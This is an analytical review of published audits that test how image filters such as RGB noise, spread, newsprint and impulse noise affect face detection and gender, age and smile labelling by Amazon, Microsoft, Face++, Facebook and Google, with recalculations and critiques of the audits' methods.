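*Two-Face* applies the same filter settings to its two sets of small images, so comparing them partly tests the effect of image size. If faces fill similar shares of the frame in both sets, a face from a 224-pixel image should keep 57 per cent as much noise as one from a 128-pixel image after both shrink to the same size. All three services should then find more of the larger faces.

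With RGB noise, Amazon's detection rate rises from 1.25 per cent on the 128-pixel images to 89 per cent on the 224-pixel ones. Face++'s rate also rises, from 20 to 35 per cent, but Microsoft's falls from 43 to 31 per cent.

Some of Microsoft's drop is due to the photographs themselves, since it missed many FairFace faces even without a filter. The table below corrects for this by dividing the number of faces each service found in the filtered images by the number it found in the unfiltered ones.

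| Service | RGB noise, 128 pixels | RGB noise, 224 pixels | Spread, 128 pixels | Spread, 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Face++ | 20% | 36% | 96% | 98% |
| Microsoft | 43% | 38% | 98% | 99% |

The spread results fit this explanation for all three services, although the differences are only one or two points. For RGB noise, the correction reduces Microsoft's fall to 5 points but does not turn it into a rise, so size cannot be the whole cause.

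Microsoft's face detector may explain part of the exception. Microsoft's *Specify a face detection model* lists three versions and describes the default, detection_01, as "Not optimized for small, side-view, or blurry faces." That version is also the only one listed as returning age, which the *Two-Face* audit needed, so the audit very probably used it. FairFace consists of Flickr photographs with no consistent viewing angle. If many of the faces are turned to the side, this detector would perform poorly on them even without noise, and adding noise would make detection harder.

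The celebrity set also has only 80 people, all Black or white, with 20 pictures of each, while the FairFace sample covers seven ethnic groups. A few celebrities whose faces a service finds easily could noticeably raise its rate. A 224-pixel file may also contain a face that was smaller in the original photograph and was later enlarged, which adds pixels but no detail.

Amazon's jump is also too large to attribute confidently to averaging. Cutting the noise by 43 per cent could cause it if Rekognition fails abruptly above a certain noise level and the two sets happen to fall on either side of that level. The counts are also consistent with the two image sizes falling into different ranges of Rekognition's internal resizing.

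### The missing experiment

A direct test would use the same photographs at several sizes, so that the people, poses and lighting don't change. The tester could crop the Chicago portraits to the face, shrink each one with area averaging to widths such as 512, 256, 128 and 64 pixels, and then apply the filter. Filtering has to come last because shrinking a filtered portrait would average away the noise.

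Each size also needs an unfiltered copy, since shrinking can hide faces without any noise. Doubango's *Face detection*, the documentation of a commercial detector, describes a test on a group selfie of 2048 by 1150 pixels. The detector found 518 faces at the original size, 88 when the software shrank the picture to a target size of 640, and 647 when it enlarged the picture to 3000. Placing every face on a plain background of one fixed size would prevent a service from resizing the small versions differently. A second run without the background would show how much the service's internal resizing matters.

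If the averaging account is right and noise matters only relative to face width, a 128-pixel face at an RGB setting of 0.2 should be about as hard to detect as a 256-pixel face at 0.4. Plotting the detection rate against the setting divided by the face width should put all sizes on roughly the same curve, except where clipping is strong or the face is close to the service's minimum size. Separate curves for each size would be evidence against the averaging account. For spread, the tester would plot the detection rate against the typical move divided by the face width, and for newsprint, against the face width divided by the cell width.

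## An audit of Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ at fixed filter strengths

In 2021, Jaiswal and three colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur posted *Two-Face*, an audit of Amazon Rekognition, Azure Face and Face++. It appeared the following year in the proceedings of a conference on web and social media. They tested whether the services' accuracy had changed since an earlier audit and whether noise would reduce it. Their three main collections supplied about 28,000 pictures per service, including filtered copies.

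### Photographs, settings and tasks

The smallest images came from CelebSET, which Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) built for the earlier audit in *Saving Face*. It shows 80 celebrities, divided equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, with ten smiling and ten unsmiling pictures of each person. Raji and colleagues estimated each person's age by subtracting the date of birth from the timestamp of the uploaded photo, so the estimate would be too high for a photo uploaded years after it was taken.

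Jaiswal and colleagues selected 500 men and 500 women from each of seven ethnic groups in FairFace, a dataset of 108,501 Flickr pictures. They also used portraits of 290 men and 307 women from the Chicago Face Database, taken with neutral expressions against a white background. They ran part of the audit on two extensions of that database, one with 88 Americans whose parents belong to different ethnic groups and the other with 142 people from New Delhi.

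| Collection | Images | Size in pixels | RGB noise | Spread | Newsprint cell | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebSET | 1,600 | 128 × 128 | 0.5 | 8 | Not used | Gender, age, smile |
| FairFace sample | 7,000 | 224 × 224 | 0.5 | 8 | Not used | Gender, age |
| Chicago Face Database | 597 | 2444 × 1718 | 0.8 | 50 | 20 pixels | Gender, age |

Only CelebSET could serve for the smile test, because FairFace has no smile labels and nobody smiles in the Chicago portraits.

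The audit counted an age estimate as correct if it was within four years of the true age. This rule puts Amazon at a disadvantage because Rekognition returns ranges that span 10 to 18 years, and the audit scored only their midpoints. If Rekognition returns 30 to 44 for a 43-year-old, the range contains the true age, but the midpoint is 37, so the answer counts as wrong.

### Accuracy without filters, and the change since 2019

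*Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues, 2024), a later audit from the same group, lists the services' gender accuracy on the unfiltered pictures. Its figures match those in *Two-Face* wherever the two overlap, so they probably come from the same measurements.

| Collection | Amazon | Face++ | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebSET | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| FairFace sample | 92.1% | 90.8% | 80.0% |
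| Chicago Face Database | 97.3% | 93.5% | 99.8% |

Raji and colleagues tested Amazon and Microsoft, but not Face++, on CelebSET in October 2019. The next table shows their results beside the later ones, which are derived from the changes that Jaiswal and colleagues report.

| Task | Amazon, 2019 | Amazon, *Two-Face* | Microsoft, 2019 | Microsoft, *Two-Face* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
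| Age | 58.4% | 40.9% | 74.1% | 52.9% |
| Smile | 94.2% | 88.6% | 79.9% | 92.9% |

The changes in gender accuracy amount to four pictures for Amazon and ten for Microsoft. Microsoft failed to find a face in ten pictures, which would account for its whole drop if the audit counted them as errors.

The fall in age accuracy looks much more serious, but a difference in scoring could have produced it. Raji and colleagues allowed "an 8-year acceptance margin" to accommodate Amazon's age ranges. The phrase could mean eight years in total or eight years on either side of the true age. Jaiswal and colleagues took it to mean four years on either side. If the earlier audit allowed eight on either side, the later one halved the tolerance. In that case, if errors were normally distributed around zero, a service with 74 per cent of its answers within eight years would have only about 43 per cent within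 four, and one with 58 per cent would have about 32 per cent. Both services did better than that in the later audit, so on this reading their age estimates had improved.

Jaiswal and colleagues suggest that the companies may have made one function worse while fixing another. The smile results do change in opposite directions at the two companies, but Microsoft's also depend on the chosen cut-off. Only the gender comparison is reasonably reliable, and it shows almost no change.

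### How many faces the services found

The filters had very unequal effects on detection.

| Collection and filter | Amazon | Face++ | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebSET, no filter | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,590 |
| CelebSET, spread | 1,549 | 1,534 | 1,552 |
| CelebSET, RGB noise | 20 | 318 | 683 |
| FairFace, no filter | 6,903 | 6,918 | 5,717 |
| FairFace, spread | 6,855 | 6,764 | 5,647 |
| FairFace, RGB noise | 6,229 | 2,461 | 2,163 |
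| Chicago portraits, newsprint | 597 | 423 | 597 |

With the spread filter, each service missed at most about 4 per cent of the faces it had found without a filter. With RGB noise, every service missed more than half of those faces in both small collections, except that Amazon still found nine tenths on FairFace. On the Chicago portraits, Amazon and Microsoft found every face under every filter. Jaiswal and colleagues report only 174 misses there, all by Face++ with the newsprint filter.

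These counts show whether a service returned a face, but the audit did not check the position of the box. Raji and colleagues applied a stricter test in 2019. They sent the uncropped CelebSET photographs and required the service's box to overlap the true one by at least half (intersection over union). Amazon scored 99.25 per cent and Microsoft 93.56 per cent on average precision, which also penalises false alarms. Those figures therefore cannot serve as a baseline for the counts in the table.

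Every picture in the audit contains a face, so the audit does not measure false alarms. A detector that reported a face in every filtered picture would have scored perfectly. Anyone repeating the test could check for this by adding filtered pictures of walls or trees.

### Missed faces and wrong labels

Jaiswal and colleagues report that RGB noise lowered gender accuracy on FairFace by 66.26 percentage points for Face++, 51.45 for Microsoft and more than 40 for Amazon. Subtracting these drops from the unfiltered accuracies leaves 24.6 per cent for Face++, 28.6 per cent for Microsoft and less than 52.1 per cent for Amazon.

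The first two scores are low because the audit counted missed faces as errors. Face++ found 2,461 of the 7,000 faces and labelled about 1,720 of those (70 per cent) correctly.

The same data show how much of each loss came from missed faces. Without a filter, Face++ correctly labelled 91.9 per cent of the faces it found. If it had kept that rate on the 2,461 faces it found after noise was added, its correct labels would have fallen from 6,358 to about 2,262, a loss of 58.5 percentage points from missed faces. The other 7.7 points of its fall came from wrong labels. The table applies this calculation to all three services.

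| Service | Faces found with RGB noise | Wrong gender labels | Correct share of faces found | Points lost to missed faces | Points lost to wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6,229 | More than 2,580 | Below 59% | 9.0 | More than 31 |
| Face++ | 2,461 | About 740 | 70% | 58.5 | 7.7 |
| Microsoft | 2,163 | About 160 | 92% | 49.7 | 1.7 |

The split is approximate because the faces that a service still finds in noise are probably the easier ones, which it would have labelled better than average without the filter. If so, wrong labels reduce accuracy somewhat more than the last column shows.

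RGB noise mostly prevented Microsoft and Face++ from detecting a face, while Amazon's Rekognition still detected most faces but often got the gender wrong. Rekognition gave about 455 wrong genders on the clean pictures and more than 2,580 on the noisy ones, where it did little better than chance. Microsoft's wrong labels rose only from about 116 to 160, because it returned no result for most of the pictures it might have mislabeled.

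Missed faces and wrong gender labels affect users of the output differently. Jaiswal and colleagues point out that social scientists have used Face++ to infer the attributes of Twitter and Instagram users. Missed faces shrink a researcher's sample by an amount the researcher can count, but a wrong gender label enters the data unnoticed unless the service gives it a low confidence score. The audit does not report Amazon's confidence scores for its wrong labels, so it is unclear whether a customer could have filtered them out.

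On CelebSET, almost all of the lost accuracy came from faces the services failed to detect. A service cannot label a face it does not find, so gender accuracy under RGB noise was at most about 20 per cent for Face++ and 43 per cent for Microsoft. Amazon's was practically zero. Under spread, Face++ had the lowest gender accuracy, at 92 per cent. About four points of its seven-point drop came from missed faces and three from wrong labels.

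### The large portraits

RGB noise at 0.8 and spread at 50 had little effect on gender labelling of the Chicago portraits. On the New Delhi portraits, gender accuracy rose by 5 points with RGB noise, or about seven pictures in a set of 142 people. The gain must have been at Face++, since the other two services started above 98 per cent and could not have risen that much.

Newsprint was the exception. It lowered gender accuracy by at least 40 points at both Amazon and Face++, in two different ways.

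Amazon found a face in all 597 newsprint portraits, so all of its errors were wrong gender labels. Its accuracy fell to 57 per cent or less, with at least 255 portraits labelled wrongly. Labelling every portrait as a woman would have given an accuracy of 51 per cent.

Face++ missed 174 of the portraits. Those misses would account for about 27 points of the drop if it had labelled the remaining faces as well as before, so at least 13 points came from wrong labels.

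Jaiswal and colleagues describe Microsoft as the most robust of the three on these portraits, and the gaps they report between groups put a lower limit on its accuracy. With newsprint, Black men and Latina women shared Microsoft's best score, and the worst group scored 11.54 points lower. The set has 93 Black men and 56 Latina women. Because these numbers have no common factor, the two groups could have identical scores only if Microsoft got all of them right or all of them wrong. The best score was therefore 100 per cent and the worst about 88 per cent. Microsoft's overall accuracy must lie between the two, a loss of at most 11 points or so.

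The two extension sets show the same pattern. Newsprint again lowered gender accuracy by at least 40 points for Amazon and Face++. On the 88 portraits of people with parents from different ethnic groups, Face++'s accuracy fell from 91 per cent to about 20 per cent. Either missed faces or gender labels that nearly all err in the same direction could produce a score that far below chance. The audit gives no detection counts for this set that would distinguish between these explanations.

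Newsprint spoiled gender labels more readily than detection, possibly because a gender classifier depends more than a detector does on skin texture, stubble and fine hair. On faces this large, the filter probably hides those details but preserves the arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth. Microsoft's result shows that the filtered images still contained the information needed for a correct label.

### Age and smile

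Age prediction was poor before anyone added noise. On CelebSET only Microsoft exceeded 50 per cent, and on the FairFace sample none of the services did. The filters made it worse in most cases:

- On CelebSET, RGB noise cut age accuracy by more than half. Spread left Face++ with about 28 per cent, the lowest of the three.
- On FairFace, RGB noise left Face++ with 6.7 per cent and Microsoft with 12.7 per cent. Spread made little difference, and Microsoft's score even rose slightly.
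- On the Chicago portraits, Microsoft stayed between about 62 and 77 per cent under all conditions. Face++ scored about 47 per cent with spread and 14 per cent with RGB noise.

Among the noisy FairFace faces that each service detected, Face++ gave an acceptable age for 19 per cent and Microsoft for 41 per cent. Microsoft's low overall score therefore comes largely from missed faces, as with gender, while Face++ usually got the age wrong even when it found the face.

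On the RGB versions of the Chicago portraits, Face++ apparently found the faces and labelled their gender about as well as before, but it got only 14 per cent of ages right. The claim in *Two-Face* that only newsprint caused a significant drop on these portraits holds for gender, but the age result qualifies it. Age accuracy was similarly low on the two extension sets, at about 15 and 13 per cent. One possible reason is that heavy grain resembles lined skin. If so, the estimates should be too high, but Jaiswal and colleagues report only whether each age fell within the margin.

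All three services identified smiles with at least 88 per cent accuracy on the unfiltered celebrity pictures. With RGB noise, Microsoft did best and Amazon worst, as in face detection. Half of the pictures show a smile, so guessing would get about half of the detected faces right. Microsoft detected only 43 per cent of the noisy faces, so its smile accuracy could not exceed 43 per cent. As with gender, the filtered smile scores on this set mainly measure whether the service detected a face.

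### Why no service comes out most robust

Jaiswal and colleagues call Microsoft the most robust service on CelebSET and the Chicago portraits, and Amazon the most robust on FairFace. The ranking changes with the dataset, so the audit does not support naming one overall winner.

It also changes with the measure. For the same 7,000 noisy FairFace pictures, three reasonable measures give three different rankings.

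| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces found | Amazon (89%) | Face++ (35%) | Microsoft (31%) |
| Correct gender, out of all pictures | Amazon (below 52%) | Microsoft (29%) | Face++ (25%) |
| Correct gender, out of faces found | Microsoft (92%) | Face++ (70%) | Amazon (below 59%) |

In the last row, the services rank in exactly the reverse of their order for faces found. This is partly a selection effect. A detector that finds only the clearest faces gives its gender classifier a much easier set to label than one that also accepts very noisy faces. Amazon's low figure in the last row therefore does not prove that its classifier is worse than Microsoft's. Comparing the classifiers would require scoring both on the pictures in which both services found a face, which the audit does not report.

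The relevant ranking depends on the user's purpose. For someone who hopes a grainy filter will keep a photograph out of automated processing, it is the first row, where Amazon is the hardest to evade. For a company that needs trustworthy labels and can tolerate missing results, it is the last row. Neither ranking carries over to newsprint, where Amazon and Microsoft found the same faces and Microsoft labelled them far better.

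### Weak points in the design

Sampling error does not explain the large effects in *Two-Face*. If the pictures are independent, a detection rate of 35 per cent on 7,000 of them has a standard error of about 0.6 points. CelebSET has only 80 people, so its effective sample is smaller, but a drop from 1,600 faces to 20 is still too large to be chance. The study's weaknesses are mostly in how the researchers chose and described the filters.

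Jaiswal and colleagues judged by eye which filtered pictures people could still recognise. They do not say how many people looked, or whether recognising meant seeing a face, telling a man from a woman, or identifying the celebrity. Viewers might see a face at a filter strength of 0.5 but fail to identify the celebrity. The audit therefore gives no human score to compare with Amazon's 1.25 per cent detection rate, which a controlled viewing test would have supplied.

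The audit does not report some filter options, including newsprint's dot pattern, so another team could not reproduce the images exactly. That team also could not recover the missing details by rerunning every service, because Microsoft has withdrawn gender prediction from general use.

Amazon's reported gender accuracy of 1.5 per cent on the celebrity pictures with noise is impossible, but the discrepancy is only four pictures. The word "drop" is more likely to mislead, because it sometimes means percentage points and sometimes a relative fall. For gender on FairFace it must mean points, since a relative fall of 51.45 per cent would leave Microsoft with more correct labels than faces it had found. For age on CelebSET it must mean a relative fall, because Amazon started at 41 per cent and could not have lost more than 50 points. The reported drop of more than 40 per cent in Amazon's gender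 accuracy on FairFace appears beside the two figures in points, so it is very probably in points too. If it were relative, Amazon's share of correct labels among the faces it found could be as high as 62 per cent instead of 59, which would not change the conclusion.

The audit also sent every picture straight to the service, whereas a careful customer might screen them first. In 2022 Microsoft announced a quality check that flags bad lighting, blur, obstructions and awkward head angles in pictures submitted for face verification. Microsoft advertised the check for matching faces, not for estimating gender or age, and did not list noise among the problems it flags. Still, an operator who screened pictures similarly would discard some of the pictures that produced wrong labels.

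The audit's main limitation is that it applied each filter at only one strength per collection. The Chicago portraits differ from the other two sets in size, lighting, pose and filter setting, so their better results cannot be attributed to any one of these differences. Testing a single strength also cannot show whether a service fails gradually or suddenly at some threshold. Jaiswal and colleagues say their immediate next step is to test other strengths.

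In their 2024 audit, Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues collected 6,579 photographs of cricketers from eight countries, cropped them to 200 by 256 pixels, and applied RGB noise at two strengths, 0.3 and 0.5. For a subset with equal numbers of men and women, they report gender accuracy separately for men and women from richer and poorer countries. The table gives the plain average of those four accuracies.

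| RGB noise | Amazon | Face++ | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 88% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 88% | 73% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 43% | 67% |

Microsoft is ahead of Amazon without noise, the two are level at a noise setting of 0.3, and Amazon leads by seven points at 0.5. Testing at only one setting would not have shown this reversal. All three services also lose much more accuracy between 0.3 and 0.5 than between no noise and 0.3, even though the noise setting increases by less.

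The cricketers' pictures have roughly the same number of pixels as the FairFace ones, but at a setting of 0.5 Microsoft labelled 67 per cent of them correctly, compared with 29 per cent on FairFace. The photographs must account for much of the difference. They come from player profiles on a cricket website, and the researchers cropped them with YOLOv5, an object-detection program, so the program had already found the face in each one. The services may also have changed between the two audits. The same setting can therefore be harder for one set of images than another, even when the images are similar in size.

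## Audits that vary the strength: Facebook, Google and later benchmarks

Testing the same photographs at many filter strengths, rather than just one, shows how strong a filter can be before a service starts missing faces, and how quickly the service fails beyond that point.

Suppose an auditor sends the same noisy photographs to two services. At an RGB noise setting of 0.3, service A finds 97 per cent of the faces and service B finds 66 per cent. At 0.5, A finds 3 per cent and B finds 34 per cent. A test at 0.3 alone would favour A, and a test at 0.5 alone would make B look far more robust. With both results, the auditor can tell that A fails abruptly somewhere around 0.4 while B declines slowly. This matters when choosing a filter, because noise slightly above 0.4 would hide nearly every face from A, but hiding them from B might take so much noise that people could not see them either.

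Plotting results across filter strengths also helps when comparing different sets of photographs. A service should start to fail at a lower strength when the faces are smaller, but one result per set can't show whether this happened or whether the service handles one set badly at every strength.

Between 2016 and 2024, researchers published tests of Facebook, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ that used image filters at more than one strength. All of these products have changed since, so the figures describe only the services of those years.

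### Facebook in 2016

Wilber and colleagues drew 100 photographs at random from PubFig, a set of news and web pictures of 200 celebrities. They applied a range of filters at several strengths each and uploaded every version to Facebook. They made 19,000 uploads, or about 190 versions of each photograph if the total covers only this experiment.

Without a filter, Facebook missed one of the 100 faces. It appeared to miss two others, but their reference boxes were wrong because the web addresses in the PubFig list now led to different pictures.

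For the noise filter, they added a normally distributed random value to each pixel's intensity, on a scale from 0 to 255. At the strongest setting, a standard deviation of 50 steps, Facebook found about 20 per cent of the faces. They report that a person has little trouble finding the faces at this strength. Their summary table gives 22 per cent for Facebook, which is effectively the same result, because the standard error with 100 photographs is about 4 points.

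A standard deviation of 50 steps out of 255 is 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to a setting of about 0.39 in GIMP's RGB noise filter. GIMP clips values that leave the permitted range, while Wilber and colleagues rescaled the whole picture to fit. If a photograph contains both black and white, and the noise reaches four standard deviations at either end, its values would run from −200 to 455. Rescaling those 655 steps to 255 would cut the contrast to about 39 per cent of the original. The noise would shrink by the same factor, so the face would stand out from it as much as before.

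The noise filter was one of eleven in their summary. The table gives the approximate share of faces Facebook found at each filter's strongest setting, along with the researchers' rating of how much it damaged the picture.

| Filter | Faces found | Damage to the picture |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 17% | Low |
| Noise | 22% | Low |
| Blur around the eyes | 30% | Low |
| White bar over the eyes | 2% | Medium |
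| Black bar over the eyes | 21% | Medium |
| Blur | 37% | Medium |
| Leopard spots | 1% | High |
| Rotation | 1% | High |
| Warp | 1% | High |
| Swirl | 34% | High |
| Darkening | 94% | High |

Most of the filters made faces harder to find for both people and Facebook. Wilber and colleagues were more interested in the exceptions, which they divided into two groups. Machine-hurting filters make Facebook miss faces in a picture that still looks reasonable, while human-hurting filters make faces hard for people to find but barely change Facebook's detection rate.

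Their machine-hurting filters include noise, bars over the eyes and leopard spots, which are irregular black patches scattered over the face. A white bar hid faces much better than a black one. They suggest this is because detectors rely on the dark shadows around the eyes, which a black bar partly imitates and a white one removes. Small, sharp leopard spots that covered 40 per cent of the face hid almost every face from Facebook, but larger or blurrier spots left most faces detectable. The strength of this filter therefore depends on the size and sharpness of the spots as well as the area they cover.

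Darkening is the paper's example of a filter that hurts human recognition. Facebook still found 94 per cent of the faces when the picture was almost entirely black. Face detectors commonly normalise contrast before they search, which largely reverses a uniform darkening. If a filter multiplies every value by 0.1, the 256 levels collapse into about 26. Stretching these back over the full range gives a coarse picture in which the eyes are still darker than the cheeks. Noise can't be reversed this way, because the image doesn't record the random value each pixel received.

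Lost contrast is also an unlikely explanation for the noise result. Rescaling reduced the contrast of the noisy pictures, but darkening reduces contrast too, and Facebook's system handled darkened pictures.

The division into two kinds of filter rests on little evidence about people. The damage ratings are subjective, and Wilber and colleagues report no test in which viewers looked for the faces. They rate the damage from leopard spots as high, yet write that people can still see the face area reasonably well. Supporting the division would require two curves for each filter, one for the machine and one for human viewers, and the study measured only the first. They cite an earlier experiment with partly hidden faces that measured both. People found 60 per cent of the faces when as little as a quarter of the face was visible, while Picasa, Google's photo program at the time, needed 60 per cent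 of the face to be visible to do about as well.

They also tested accessories, which hid faces less well than most of the strong filters. In one laboratory collection, Facebook found 96 per cent of people in sunglasses and 88 per cent of people in scarves. In another, it found 95 per cent of people in hats. Its rate fell to 57 per cent only for the scarves in the second collection, which usually covered the nose as well as the mouth.

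### Google in 2017

Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, searched separately for the noise level at which the API failed on each photograph. They tested Cloud Vision, Google's commercial image-analysis service, on its public demonstration website on April 7, 2017.

They used impulse noise, also called salt-and-pepper noise. At a density of p, each colour value becomes 0 with probability p/2, becomes 255 with probability p/2, and otherwise stays the same. They raised the density from 5 per cent in steps of 5 per cent until the service no longer detected the face. Across 40 portraits from the Faces94 collection, 20 of women and 20 of men, this happened at an average density of 23.8 per cent.

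Noise at a density of 23.8 per cent changes about 56 per cent of the pixels if the draws for red, green and blue are independent. The formula treats the three values separately, so a pixel keeps its original colour only if none of them changes, and the probability of that is 0.762³, or 44 per cent.

The density can be converted to a standard deviation for comparison with the other tests. A mid-grey value moves by half the range with probability p and otherwise does not change, so its error has a standard deviation of 0.5√p. At 23.8 per cent, that is 0.24, almost exactly the noise that GIMP's RGB filter leaves in a mid-grey area at a setting of 0.5. Google tended to lose a face at about the noise level that Jaiswal and colleagues later used on their small portraits. Facebook lost four fifths of its faces at a lower level, 0.20, but the photographs were different, so this does not show that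 its detector was worse than Google's.

Average breaking points and detection curves are closely related. If every face stays lost once the service has missed it, the average breaking point is

5% × (S₀ + S₅ + S₁₀ + S₁₅ + …),

where S₅ is the share of faces that the service still finds at a density of 5 per cent, and S₀ is 1 because it finds every face without noise. The average is therefore roughly the area under the curve of detection against density. It runs slightly high, because a face recorded at 25 per cent may have disappeared anywhere between 20 and 25. If the true breaking points are evenly spread within the steps, their average is about 21 per cent.

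An average does not show the shape of the curve. If 10 of the 40 faces failed at 20 per cent and the other 30 at 25, the average would be 23.75 per cent, which rounds to the published figure. The average would be the same if 20 faces failed at 10 per cent, 10 at 35 and 10 at 40, but half the faces would then survive three times as much noise as the rest. Hosseini and colleagues plot the whole curve for ordinary photographs of objects and animals. Over 100 of these pictures, the service gave entirely unrelated labels at an average density of 14.25 per cent, and it did so for every picture by 35 per cent. For faces they publish only the average and two examples, one that failed at 20 per cent and one at 30.

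Stopping at the first miss can also record a face as lost because of chance errors in one picture. Each noisy picture contains a new set of random errors, so the service may miss a face in one picture but find it in another at the same density. Sending several noisy copies at each density would distinguish chance misses from a real limit.

The test also used only 40 portraits, the first 20 in each category rather than a random sample. Hosseini and colleagues say that Gaussian noise, the kind GIMP's RGB filter adds, gave similar results, but they give no figures. They assert that people still perceive the original content of the noisy pictures but, like Wilber and colleagues, report no test with viewers.

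### Removing the noise before detection

Hosseini and colleagues then filtered the noisy versions of all 140 of their face and object photographs and submitted them again. For impulse noise they used a weighted-average filter, which works because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. For Gaussian noise they used a low-pass filter, which smooths the picture. Google returned "mostly the same outputs" for the filtered pictures as for the originals, but they don't state how many of the 40 faces Google detected again.

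For two faces and one page of text in their published examples, cleaning reduced the typical (root-mean-square) error from at least 57 steps out of 255 to about 3 to 6. This is equivalent to the peak signal-to-noise ratio they report for the cleaned pictures, 33 to 40 decibels.

Impulse noise is unusually easy to remove. At a density of 23.8 per cent, 76 per cent of the values are still correct, and the wrong ones are all 0 or 255, so a program can find them and replace them using the intact values nearby. Gaussian noise changes every value by an unknown amount, so a filter can only average it away, which blurs the face. This blur does less harm to a large portrait than to a 128-pixel one. Removing the noise would therefore probably work less well on RGB noise in small pictures, but the study gives no separate result for that case.

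Hosseini and colleagues also knew which noise they had added and chose the filter to match. A service would have to identify the noise first, or run the same filter on every customer's picture and lose some detail in the clean ones. They give no results for clean pictures passed through their filters. Still, the experiment shows that the noisy pictures contained enough information for Google's existing detector to find at least some of the faces it had missed, so Google could recover those faces by filtering the pictures, without retraining the detector.

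### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

The largest test of this kind came in two versions. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson, 2021) compared face detectors from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In 2022, Dooley and colleagues added three open academic detectors, MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face, and changed how they scored the results.

They took 66,662 photographs from four collections. Adience consists of pictures cropped around one central face, and each UTKFace picture also has one main subject. The Casual Conversations Dataset supplied single frames from videos of actors. MIAP, an extension of Google's Open Images collection, consists of whole scenes, sometimes with several people. Counting the 75 damaged versions of each photograph, the test used 5,066,312 images. The damage came from the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions:

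- Noise: Gaussian, shot (the graininess of light itself) and impulse.
- Blur: out of focus, frosted glass, motion, and zoom, as when a camera moves rapidly towards its subject.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

The 2021 paper dates the calls to the services to May 19–29, 2021, while the 2022 paper dates them to July 2021. The researchers used Microsoft's detection_03, then its newest model, which Microsoft described as its best for small, side-view and blurry faces. *Two-Face* very probably used a different Microsoft detector, the older detection_01.

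The 2021 version counts a damaged picture as an error if the service finds more or fewer faces in it than in the clean picture. None of the collections came with boxes around every face, so the researchers drew boxes by hand on 772 pictures to check this simple score. The errors in the face count correlated at 0.91 with a measure based on overlapping boxes.

Under this rule, pictures with more people are more likely to count as errors. If a corruption has an independent 2 per cent chance of hiding each face, it changes the count in 2 per cent of single portraits and in 18 per cent of pictures of ten people. This makes error rates hard to compare across collections. They averaged about 19 per cent on Adience and about 9 per cent on both the Casual Conversations frames and UTKFace.

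Of the three commercial services, Microsoft had the fewest errors on Adience and MIAP, and Amazon had the fewest on the other two collections. Google did worse than Microsoft on all four. Under the stricter scoring of 2022, the commercial services as a group beat the open detectors on every collection, but MogFace alone beat all three services on UTKFace. MogFace came out in late 2021, after the services were tested, so it may have benefited from being newer.

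Damage to the pictures also made Amazon's estimates of gender and age less accurate. On the Casual Conversations frames, Rekognition gave the wrong gender for 9.1 per cent of the clean pictures and 21.6 per cent of the damaged ones. Its age estimates, taken as the midpoint of each range, were off by an average of 5.9 years for clean pictures and 8.3 years for damaged ones.

The main results average over all five severities, so they do not show how each service's performance changes as severity increases. A service that fails only at the fifth severity can get the same score as one that loses a few faces at every severity. The researchers released their raw data, so anyone can still separate the results by severity.

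### Scoring each system against itself

Both versions of the benchmark score a system against its own result for the clean picture, which can make a sensitive detector look fragile. The 2022 version compares the positions of the boxes as well as their number.

In a street scene with ten faces, six of them small, one detector might find all ten in the clean picture while another finds only the four large ones. After a corruption, both find the same four. The second detector gets a perfect score because its output didn't change. The first loses marks for six faces that the second never found, even though it did just as well on the corrupted picture and better on the clean one.

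False alarms cause a similar problem. If a detector mistakes a lampshade for a face in the clean picture, the lampshade is counted as a real face. The score then drops if a corruption removes the mistake. Measuring how many real faces a service finds in noisy pictures would require hand-drawn boxes for the whole collection.

The choice of score also affects which corruption looks worst. In 2022, on the overlap of boxes, each service had its lowest precision with these corruptions:

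| Collection | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adience | Impulse noise | Shot noise | Snow |
| Casual Conversations | Zoom blur | Zoom blur | Zoom blur |
| MIAP | Zoom blur | Zoom blur | Zoom blur |
| UTKFace | Elastic stretching | Elastic stretching | Elastic stretching |

The 2021 face counts give nearly the same results as the overlap scores for the first three collections, but not for UTKFace. There, shot noise changed the count most often for Amazon and Microsoft, and altered contrast did so for Google. A likely reason is that elastic stretching moves the outline of a face, so the service still finds the face but draws a different box around it. This lowers the overlap score without changing the count. The count is more relevant to someone who wants to avoid detection.

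### Noise at the three services

The regression tables in the 2021 paper report the odds that the face count changes, which is the probability that it changes divided by the probability that it stays the same. The table below divides the odds under Gaussian noise by the odds under altered brightness, usually one of the milder corruptions. A value of 10 means that the odds of a changed count were ten times as high with noise.

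| Collection | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adience | 17 | 39 | 2.5 |
| Casual Conversations | 9.7 | 44 | 4.0 |
| MIAP | 3.8 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| UTKFace | 15 | 23 | 4.2 |

Microsoft has the highest ratio on every collection and Google the lowest. A low ratio can also mean that altered brightness did unusual harm, which partly explains Google's 2.5 on Adience. But Dooley and colleagues compared the error rates directly and also found that Google handled noise better than the other two services did, while noise was among the hardest corruptions for Microsoft on all four collections.

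They suspect that Google cleans noisy pictures before searching them, as Hosseini and colleagues had proposed to Google four years earlier. The results fit this guess, but outsiders cannot check it, and a detector trained on noisy pictures could produce the same results. On Adience, snow, fog and altered contrast each changed Google's face counts much more often than noise did.

Microsoft's result is harder to reconcile with *Two-Face*, in which Microsoft detected more noisy celebrity faces than Amazon did. The tests used different photographs and probably different detection models. Averaging over five severities may also matter, because it hides any change in ranking as the noise increases. Microsoft and Amazon swapped ranks in this way in the 2024 test of cricketers' portraits.

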